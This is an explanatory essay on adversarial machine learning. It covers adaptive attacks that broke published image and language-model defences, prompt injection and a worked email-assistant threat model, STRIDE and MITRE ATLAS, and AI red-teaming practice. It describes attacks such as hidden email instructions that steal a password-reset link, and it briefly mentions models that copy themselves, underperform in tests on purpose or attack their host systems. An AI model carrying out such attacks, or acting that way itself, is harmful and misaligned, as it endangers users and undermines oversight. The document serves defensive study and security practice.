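Carlini demonstrated this on a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences. The model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Under its designers' own attack, accuracy on a sample of pictures rose to 100%, although a working attack should lower it. He reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

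The talk doesn't name the defence, but the details match Sabre, which Carlini had broken shortly before in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). Sabre's designers released four versions of their code, and Carlini beat each with a tiny edit. The published results should already have worried reviewers, since one showed the model classifying about 93% of pictures correctly against an attacker who was allowed to turn every picture plain grey. GPT-4 spotted the problem when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and an image of the results.

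Sabre's designers had described it as robust to adaptive attacks. They told Carlini that by "adaptive attacks" they meant AutoAttack, and that they had intended Sabre to resist only the attacks in their paper. The case also suggests that security specialists did not always know better than machine learning researchers, since reviewers for a security conference accepted the paper.

Carlini admitted that one bad paper proves little, so he also showed the best results. Around 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising so steadily that he could imagine it reaching about 90% by 2024. Instead it levelled off. A copy of the leaderboard on his website, *Initial Query*, has a top score of 71.07%, from 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models for the same test, and the best reaches 75.28%. That model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary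 model.

"Very limited progress" is a little harsh, since Mądry's group started from 46% in 2017. But a quarter of the pictures are still misclassified when an attacker can change each colour value by only about 3% of its range. None of the models in Bunzel's list is newer than 2024, which suggests that many researchers have moved on, but that can't explain why progress slowed before 2024, when interest was still high.

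Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time. A picture has a correct label, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a text gives instructions for building a bomb. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly along a gradient, as with a picture. Adam Gleave, one of the organisers, asked whether the smaller number of possible inputs might make text easier to defend. Carlini thought it might, but said defences would be much harder to evaluate. He could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. He advised choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial examples.

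### Language models and the return of fixed tests

Later defences for language models dealt mainly with jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Many designers tested their defences against lists of known attack texts. Others ran a published attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence.

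In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller groups. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, such as an automated search or a language model trained on its own successes and failures. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

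| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that checks the text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
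| A hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The last row is a direct test of Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions again. An attacker who knew nothing about this succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew how MELON worked, so keeping the design secret would have added little protection. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that a fixed, standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr's group reached 96% in the same setting with adaptive attacks.

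The group also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. With images, by contrast, simple algorithms had found adversarial examples far better than people could. Evaluating a language model is therefore more like ordinary security work, where the best attacks usually come from experts who study one system closely.

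These figures measure whether a determined attacker can succeed, not how often real attackers do. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters they could see the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider often can't. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The group considers filters useful against casual attackers.

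They also wrote that adaptive testing had become "strictly worse" than it was a decade earlier. Tramèr's count makes this doubtful, since hardly any of the defences of 2017 had faced an adaptive attack either. A safer claim is that adaptive testing was a norm nearly everyone followed by 2020, at least in form, and that it lapsed when researchers turned to language models. Many of the people who had established the norm were still active, and their papers were easy to find, but the methods worked less well on language models. With images, a designer could download a strong attack and adapt it in a few days, whereas no automated attack on language models was as reliable.

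### Whether the new problems are too vague to solve

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attributed the lack of progress mainly to the difficulty of the problems. They argued that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

The attacker's goal has become harder to define. Researchers used to count misclassified pictures, but now they have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and people disagree about that. They also place no limit on the input, so it is unclear what counts as an attack. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but nobody has learned anything.

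Unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, is one problem that has become much harder to define. It used to mean making the model behave as if it had never been trained on a particular example, and exact solutions existed. Researchers now try to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology, and no one can say precisely how to separate the two.

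A vague goal also makes defences harder to build. Mądry's group could train against the worst change within a limit because they had specified the limit. Designers who can't specify one mostly train on attacks they already know, or add filters.

Evaluation also introduces errors. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without saying so, which can prevent other teams from repeating a test.

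Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real threats. This has some merit, since few real attackers ever cared about changing pixels by 3%. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples, because a model never needs to explain how to build a bomb in any context. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones.

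The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they think average behaviour has improved while the worst case has improved little. Later results have been mixed. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. A safeguard that holds in one such test may still fail against a better attack, as many image defences did.

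Making attacks take more effort helps against a flood of petty fraud, because most fraudsters will give up. It helps much less when one success is enough to do the harm, as with a working recipe for a weapon. Companies can also make attacks harder by adding many safeguards and keeping the details secret, but then outsiders can't run the adaptive tests that would show whether the safeguards work. Rando's group sees this as a step back towards security through obscurity, the opposite of Kerckhoffs's principle.

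For work meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend smaller problems with exact definitions, like the earlier problem of resisting small changes to pictures. Thousands of papers left that problem unsolved, but its exact definition allowed Carlini to expose a bad defence in two days and lets anyone measure how much the good ones have improved.

Prompt injection may be the best place to try this with language models. The attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the model took it. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Nasr's group used, measures attack success this way in simulated tasks, and also checks whether the model still does its job. New tasks take a lot of work to build, however, and although the scoring is exact, the attacker can write anything, so testers can't be sure they have found the worst attack.

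## Threat modelling for systems that contain models

An adaptive attack can show that a defence fails against one kind of attacker, but not whether that attacker is the one a company should worry about or whether there is an easier way in. Engineers answer these questions by writing a threat model, which has to cover the whole product: the machine learning model, the software around it, the data that reaches it and anything its outputs can trigger.

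### How engineers build a threat model

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the procedure for a team that is still designing its software. It comes down to five steps:

1. Draw the data flows. The team writes down what the system is for and what in it needs protecting, then draws its parts as shapes and the data moving between them as arrows.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. One such line runs between the public internet and a company's own network. Software should check data that crosses a boundary, and may have to block it.
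3. List the threats. A useful entry names the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does and what harm follows.
4. Rank the threats by severity.
5. Choose mitigations, record each one as a piece of work, and test that it does its job. A mitigation that only slows an attacker down is still worth having.

Microsoft recommends at least two hours for the meeting, with most of the first hour spent on agreeing how the system works.

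STRIDE, the list from Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo, helps with the third step. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm threats from the diagram, but found they did better with some structure. With STRIDE, they check whether each part of the diagram is open to any of six types of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiating an action, information disclosure (data reaching people who shouldn't see it), denial of service (crashing or overloading a system so others can't use it) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

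Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker will catch. It advises writing down the design's assumptions, for example that every logged-in user means well, and asking what happens if they are false.

### An assistant that reads and answers email

Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies by itself. The data flows are:

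1. Anyone on the internet can send a message to the user's mailbox.
2. The user types a request, such as "Answer anything about Friday's meeting".
3. The assistant fetches messages from the mailbox.
4. The assistant joins the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into a single text, and sends it to a language model run by another firm.
5. The model returns a command, such as an instruction to send a certain reply to a certain address.
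6. The assistant carries out the command, using the user's own access rights.

An engineer would mark trust boundaries where mail arrives from the internet and where text leaves for the other firm. The most important boundary, however, is inside the text in flow 4, between the user's words and the strangers' words. The company wants the model to follow the user's instructions and treat the strangers' words only as information, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably separates them.

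Any competent security engineer going through STRIDE should find the threats in the middle column, but finding those in the right column requires some knowledge of how models behave.

| Type | Ordinary threat | Threat that takes knowledge of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker forges the address of the user's manager | A stranger words an email so that the model takes part of it for the user's request |
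| Tampering | An intruder edits the standing instructions on the company's server | Spammers send mail designed to distort the next model, if the company trains on users' mail |
| Repudiation | No record shows whether the user or the assistant sent a reply | The record shows the reply, but nobody can tell which of 40 messages led the model to write it |
| Information disclosure | A bug shows one user's mail to another | The model puts a detail from a confidential message into a reply to someone else |
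| Denial of service | An attacker sends thousands of long emails and uses up the budget for running the model | One email contains text that sets off the model's safeguards, so it refuses to process the inbox |
| Elevation of privilege | A bug lets an ordinary employee read the whole company's mail | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant search the mailbox and send what it finds |

Every threat on the right fits one of STRIDE's six types, so the types are not out of date. But an analyst who thinks of an email only as data won't ask whether it could contain instructions that the model would follow. STRIDE also offers little help with mistakes that no attacker caused, such as a reply that promises a customer a refund the company never offered.

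The team would probably rank hidden instructions (prompt injection) first, because any stranger can try them by sending an email. The team might write the threat out in full like this: "An attacker knows the user's address and knows that the assistant sends replies unsupervised. The attacker requests a password reset for one of the user's other accounts, then sends the user an email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to copy the reset link into its reply. The attacker uses the link to take over the account."

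The team could filter out such instructions, but adaptive attacks usually got past the filters that Nasr's group tested, so it should assume that some instructions will reach the model. It could also let the assistant reply only to people who have written to the user. That would stop the assistant from forwarding mail to a third party, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker has written to the user and will get the reply. A better rule is to let the assistant see only the conversation it is answering, so that hidden instructions can reveal little the attacker hasn't already seen. But the assistant then couldn't look up an old invoice to answer a customer's question. The company could restore that ability and ask the user to approve each reply, which works as long as the user reads them.

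### Asking for realistic attackers

Researchers who defended image classifiers seldom started from a real product. In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised this habit in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The group included Goodfellow, who had helped to explain adversarial examples. They found that well over fifty papers on defences shared the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture that the model gets right and may change it only slightly. They knew of no work that both used these rules to secure a real system and included any threat modelling.

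Many of the papers justified the rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The cars' designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) proposed starting from what a real attacker can submit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers don't mind, but the match has to remain watchable. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a convincing case in which the attacker needs the change to the input to be invisible, and didn't find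 one.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how much the rules mattered in a small experiment on the handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they changed only the background of each picture, leaving the digit easy to read, the model got every picture wrong. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, without using any information about the model's internals, and half the time they caused an error within six attempts.

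Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a defence which makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures is less secure, since an attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the defence gets one wrong. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Which view is right depends on how many attempts a particular product allows and how much effort or money each one takes, so a threat model of the product would have to cover both.

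### Lists of attacks without a system

Microsoft extended its threat modelling procedure to machine learning in November 2019. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* for both security engineers and data scientists, because few people had both sets of skills. They told teams to assume an attacker had already corrupted their training data, and gave them questions for a security review, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" They also translated each attack into terms a security engineer would recognise. For example, an adversarial example that produces the attacker's chosen answer corresponds to a remote elevation of privilege.

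Shostack, who had worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, welcomed the effort but thought it skipped the diagram. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), he took an example from a companion document, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image and changes the model's finding from normal to abnormal. According to the document, the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and concluded otherwise. A patient might obtain and alter a copy of the X-ray, but would need permission to write to the hospital's image store to put it back. The attack is real, but how much a hospital should worry depends on who has that permission.

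He also didn't expect analysts to find such attacks with STRIDE unless they had special training, and the email example supports this. His other complaint was that, judging by the long lists of review questions, a security adviser would arrive at the end of a project, when the design is hard to change.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, divided a generic system into nine parts, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks in them. Adversarial examples came first in its top ten, although McGraw and colleagues suspected that they received too much attention. Most of the other nine concerned data or sloppy engineering. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack called the work an important step but found it more useful as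 a finished analysis than as a tool for analysing other systems. Working through 78 overlapping risks takes a team much longer than going through STRIDE's six types of threat, which can be done in an afternoon.

The generic system also ends at the model's outputs, but in real products much of the risk comes from how those outputs are used. When Evtimov and colleagues reviewed deployed systems with full access, they found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one acted on data it wasn't built to handle. Making each model more accurate didn't fix this. In the email assistant, too, the worst threat depends on how the model's output is connected to the ability to send mail.

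### Shared catalogues and the spread of the practice

Later guidance mostly consisted of catalogues of attacks. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with help from 11 other organisations. They copied the layout of ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques that security analysts already used, so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new format. In a survey described in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security analysts generally regarded the danger as futuristic.

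The matrix became MITRE ATLAS in 2021. In September 2025, its maintainers added techniques aimed at AI agents, which act through other software as the email assistant does. The catalogue then held 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and each technique was labelled by the strength of the evidence that it works (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In February 2026, MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the techniques that attackers can't do without, since blocking those would stop many attacks at once (Sundar, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, 2026). By May, ATLAS had moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

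Other organisations published their own catalogues and guidance. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web flaws, published a top ten list of risks for applications built on language models in 2023, with prompt injection first. It later added a list for agents. NIST issued a taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and revised it in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO, a framework for threat modelling agents, in 2025, and the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on adopting agents carefully in 2026.

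In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated ATLAS, OWASP's lists, NIST's taxonomy and others on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's own framework got full marks. They gave ATLAS a "No" for agents and their tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents three months earlier. The catalogues do differ in what they cover, but the comparison is a poor guide to which is best. A catalogue helps only with the third step of the procedure, so a team that starts from ATLAS still has to draw a diagram of its own system to find out which techniques apply.

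The four markers of adoption give these dates:

| Marker | Ordinary software | Systems that contain models |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1999 | 2018 for research papers (Gilmer and colleagues), 2019 for products (Marshall and colleagues) |
| Published guidance or tools | 2001 | 2019, Microsoft's guidance |
| Routine expectation | 2004, at Microsoft | No date for the industry as a whole |
| Legal or contractual requirement | 2020s | Partial, with the main EU duties postponed |

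In 2013, Biggio's group described an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, but only for a single classifier. For whole products, the proposal to do threat modelling and the guidance on how to do it appeared together, because Microsoft could adapt a method it had used for years.

Threat modelling has been slower to become routine. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. Threat modelling requires more than that, so it can hardly be standard. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to address data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, which is difficult without some kind of threat model. But an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital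 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### What AI companies mean by a threat model

Leading AI companies also use the term in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. There it usually means a way that something a model can do could lead to a disaster. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, threat models are the ways in which systemic risks "may develop or materialize".

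In a simplified biology example, someone without training wants to make a dangerous pathogen. A model helps with the steps that would otherwise need an expert, and the person then obtains the materials, produces the pathogen and releases it. The company developing the model works out which steps a model could make easier, decides how capable a model would have to be for its help to matter, and prepares safeguards before releasing a model that capable.

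Security engineers look for what could go wrong in a particular system, whereas safety teams start from a capability and consider the harm it could cause in the world. An engineer using STRIDE would therefore miss the biological threat, unless the company had already decided to treat dangerous knowledge as something it must protect. The user has logged in properly, changes no data and gains no extra rights, and the model does what the user asks.

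Safety threat models are much harder to check than security ones. An engineer can find out whether a data flow exists by reading the code, but nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot would finish a biological weapon. Companies have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can answer an expert's questions.

OpenAI's choice of which dangers to track reflects this difficulty. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that, to qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Measurability is an odd requirement from a security point of view, since a threat can be serious even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a separate list of less understood risks, including models that copy themselves or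 deliberately underperform in tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company was still developing threat models for these.

Both meanings of threat modelling apply when the model itself is the possible attacker. In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, and to explain how it had reduced them, once a model passed a certain threshold in AI research ability. Such a model would work inside the company's network, with accounts and permissions, so its developers would need to know which systems it can reach and which boundaries it would have to cross.

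### Threat modelling in the 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues recommend threat modelling for this situation. Their paper, which they describe as a field-wide agenda, came mainly from the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND. It includes a project to study how AI agents could attack the computers that host them, whether the attack starts with a person, another AI system or the agent's own misaligned goals. They suggest listing what an agent can do that a human intruder can't, and vice versa. For example, an agent can run thousands of probes at once without tiring, but it can't plug in a USB stick or follow an employee through a locked door.

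The researchers chose their priorities in stages. After five interviews they had a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and scored projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

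average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance scores, they converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording the experts had received. A 5 therefore counted ten times as much as a 4.

Threat modelling of AI as an attacker ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness in the published list but was outside the top ten for importance. Its raw cost-effectiveness score was the sixth highest, but the researchers had moved one higher-scoring project to the list of most important priorities. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security resources. Its importance score was less than a third of threat modelling's, but it would take far less effort or had fewer competitors.

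The rankings depend on very few people. Threat modelling's average importance score of 29.13 is possible only if eight experts gave it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. If one of those 4s had been a 5, the average would have been about 40, which would have ranked it sixth in importance. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited largely through professional networks, that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgments, and that the conversion may exaggerate extreme scores.

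They also declare commercial interests. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of these are founders who own shares in it. Irregular helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and several of the recommendations could expand its market. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers, who were told of these interests, check whether the paper's method or recommendations favoured either company. The declaration doesn't name the threat modelling project, but the project's proposed work includes red-team exercises and tests of how easily attackers can manipulate agents, both close to what Irregular sells.

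## Red teaming and what changed when AI companies adopted it

A red team tests a threat model's predictions by playing the attacker. Security specialists had an established procedure for this long before AI companies adopted the term. The companies dropped much of that procedure and applied the rest to harms that security red teams had rarely considered.

Before AI companies adopted the term, "red teaming" already meant both testing systems by breaking into them and arguing against the assumptions in a plan. The US military used red for the Soviet side in Cold War exercises, although *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified systems in the 1980s, and the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver showed how much such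 a team could find. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learned to argue against the assumptions in their own side's plans.

### A security engagement from start to finish

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a demanding procedure for red teaming banks and other financial firms. Testers attack the live systems a bank depends on, and only a small group at the bank knows about the test. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, get no warning, so the test also shows whether they notice an attack and how they respond. These tests target people and procedures as well as systems, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system by itself.

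Suppose the testers' goal is to make a bank send a fraudulent payment. The engagement would go roughly like this:

1. **Rules of engagement.** The bank and the testers agree on the goal, the permitted methods, the systems that are off limits and the testers' legal protection. They also plan for accidents, because an attack on live systems can crash them or expose customers' data.
2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers find out which criminals attack banks like this one, and how. They collect public information about the bank's staff and suppliers, look for leaked passwords, and scan for computers they can reach from outside. They may even send someone into the building under a false identity.
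3. **Exploitation.** They get in through one weakness, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password, and then move from computer to computer until they reach the payment system.
4. **Reporting.** The testers write down what they did, and the blue team writes down what it saw. In France, Banque de France's *TIBER-FR National Implementation Guide* (2025) also schedules a workshop for replaying the attack.
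5. **Retest.** The bank fixes the weaknesses, and testers repeat the attacks that worked to check that the fixes hold and have not opened new holes.

A full test costs so much that the ECB expects firms to do one only about every three years. An outside authority follows the test closely, and nobody passes or fails. EU law now requires some financial firms to run these tests.

### How red teaming reached AI

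In 2018, researchers studying the malicious use of AI urged developers to adopt established practices from computer security, and named extensive red teaming as one clearly worth adopting. Microsoft officially formed its AI Red Team the same year, building on its existing red teaming work. At first the team mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to evade classifiers, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

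In 2020, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended that all AI developers run red team exercises to look for flaws in plans and organisations as well as in technical systems. It noted that few developers had expertise in threat modelling or adversarial machine learning, and suggested that specialists from different companies could form a shared community.

When AI companies adopted red teaming, the task changed from breaking into a network to getting a language model to produce something harmful. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers in 2022 and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers typed messages to a chatbot until it did. DeepMind automated the same task by having one language model write the attacks on another.

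The best-known event of this kind took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with the White House as co-host. More than 2,000 volunteers, including children and others who couldn't program, tried to make eight language models misbehave, for example by insisting on a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the event was a good way to educate the public. But CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* also reported some experts' view that such prompting is closer to stress testing than to security red teaming, and expressed hope that future events would include actual hacking.

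Two months later President Biden issued an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. Its definition closely followed the wording of the 2020 proposal, but covered only the "AI system" and not plans or organisations. The first flaws it listed were harmful or discriminatory outputs. The order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share their red-team results with the government.

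AI red teaming spread fast, judged by the four markers of adoption. It went from a proposal in 2018 to published methods in 2022, and to standard practice at leading companies and a government order in 2023. Threat modelling for ordinary software took more than twenty years to go from proposal to law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act still requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. Red teaming spread quickly partly because a company could say it had red-teamed a model after doing almost any amount of work.

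### The missing stages

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the home of CERT/CC, compared 69 papers on security red teaming with 99 on AI red teaming. Their paper, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reports which stages of an engagement appeared in each group.

| Stage | Security papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement (agreeing on scope and rules) | Some | None |
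| Scanning for ways in | Some | None |
| Analysing the weaknesses found | Some | None |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Some | None |
| Exploiting an AI component | None | All |

The last row may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers, since an attack on a model would naturally count as AI red teaming. The other rows are more informative. A tester who starts with a chat window and an instruction to misbehave has nothing to scan and no route to plan, so the early stages are skipped. Often the threat model is skipped too. Some jailbreak studies, for instance, measure how often a model reveals forbidden information but don't consider whether an attacker could find it through a web search.

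A count of papers can't show what companies do in private, and Microsoft's account contains a counterexample. In one operation, its AI Red Team did only ordinary security work on a video-processing product that used generative AI. The team scanned the services behind the product and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and possibly reached the product's internal resources. Microsoft updated the program and isolated it from the network.

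### Vague aims and few reports

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined how companies set up and report their tests. It covered six exercises (the DEF CON event and five by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) and 104 research papers. Most exercises had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the easiest harms to produce. Experts had more freedom, and two companies mentioned six or seven months of testing before release.

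The developers had no standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks. No developer disclosed the total cost. Every exercise found problems, but none stopped a release. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

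The lack of blocked releases is weak evidence for this charge. The ECB's tests don't shut banks down either, because their purpose is to find things to fix. It is more concerning that developers often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems had gone away. In a security engagement, testers would check this with a retest. But the six cases come from public reports, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed. And in every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

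Feffer's group also objects to what researchers choose to test. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with outputs that nobody should accept, such as leaked private data. The group counts bomb-making instructions as disputed, since anyone can find some in an encyclopaedia. But it acknowledges that researchers often ask about bombs because developers have promised that their models won't answer, so an answer proves that the safeguards failed. The imbalance is therefore probably less wasteful than it looks.

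The SEI comparison and this study support each other less than they seem to, because Feffer, Sinha and their colleague Hoda Heidari worked on both.

### Microsoft's lessons

By October 2024 Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Its central advice is to start from a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. The same model may help people write stories in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where a mistake can do far more damage.

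The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones. One model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team placed the same words over a picture. The most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions a product contained. They then used prompt injection to make the product's model write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract users' private data. The operation included both reconnaissance and exploitation, as a conventional security red team engagement does.

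Bullwinkel and colleagues departed from security tradition by sometimes playing users who meant no harm. They pretended to be people in distress, including some who talked of hurting themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. They also prompted an image generator 50 times for each of several scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's sex, and counted how often it showed each person as a man or a woman. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone extracts it on purpose.

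Accidental harms are harder to retest after a fix. A security tester can usually repeat an attack and see whether the patch stops it. A model may give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, and nobody knows which other wordings would trigger the same behaviour. Microsoft therefore repeats rounds of attack and repair, as it did for its Phi-3 language models, until attacks become difficult to carry out. Its team expects prompt injection to be largely contained, as buffer overflows have been through layers of protection, though containing those took decades.

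Microsoft's paper describes the company's own work, including five cases it chose. The paper doesn't report what share of operations found serious flaws or what share of flaws product teams fixed.

### Pressure from inside the company

A red team can follow every stage and still achieve little if its managers don't want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described tests that began only after engineers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay.

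One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the blue team should win to avoid trouble later. Another tester broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors, and his furious superiors ordered the team to stop. These managers treated a bad test result as a threat to the schedule, while Microsoft's security team in 2005 had treated one as a reason to repeat earlier work.

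Other teams had tasks too narrow to cause such trouble. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would use them. Red teams were also often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

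Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and Ren and colleagues found some participants through others, so the accounts may come from overlapping circles. Companies elsewhere may face different pressures. But none of the problems is unique to AI, and the ECB's procedure guards against several of them. Firms can't quietly call off an awkward test when an outside authority is monitoring it, and a test without a pass mark gives managers less reason to want a particular side to win.

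### A branch of security or something else

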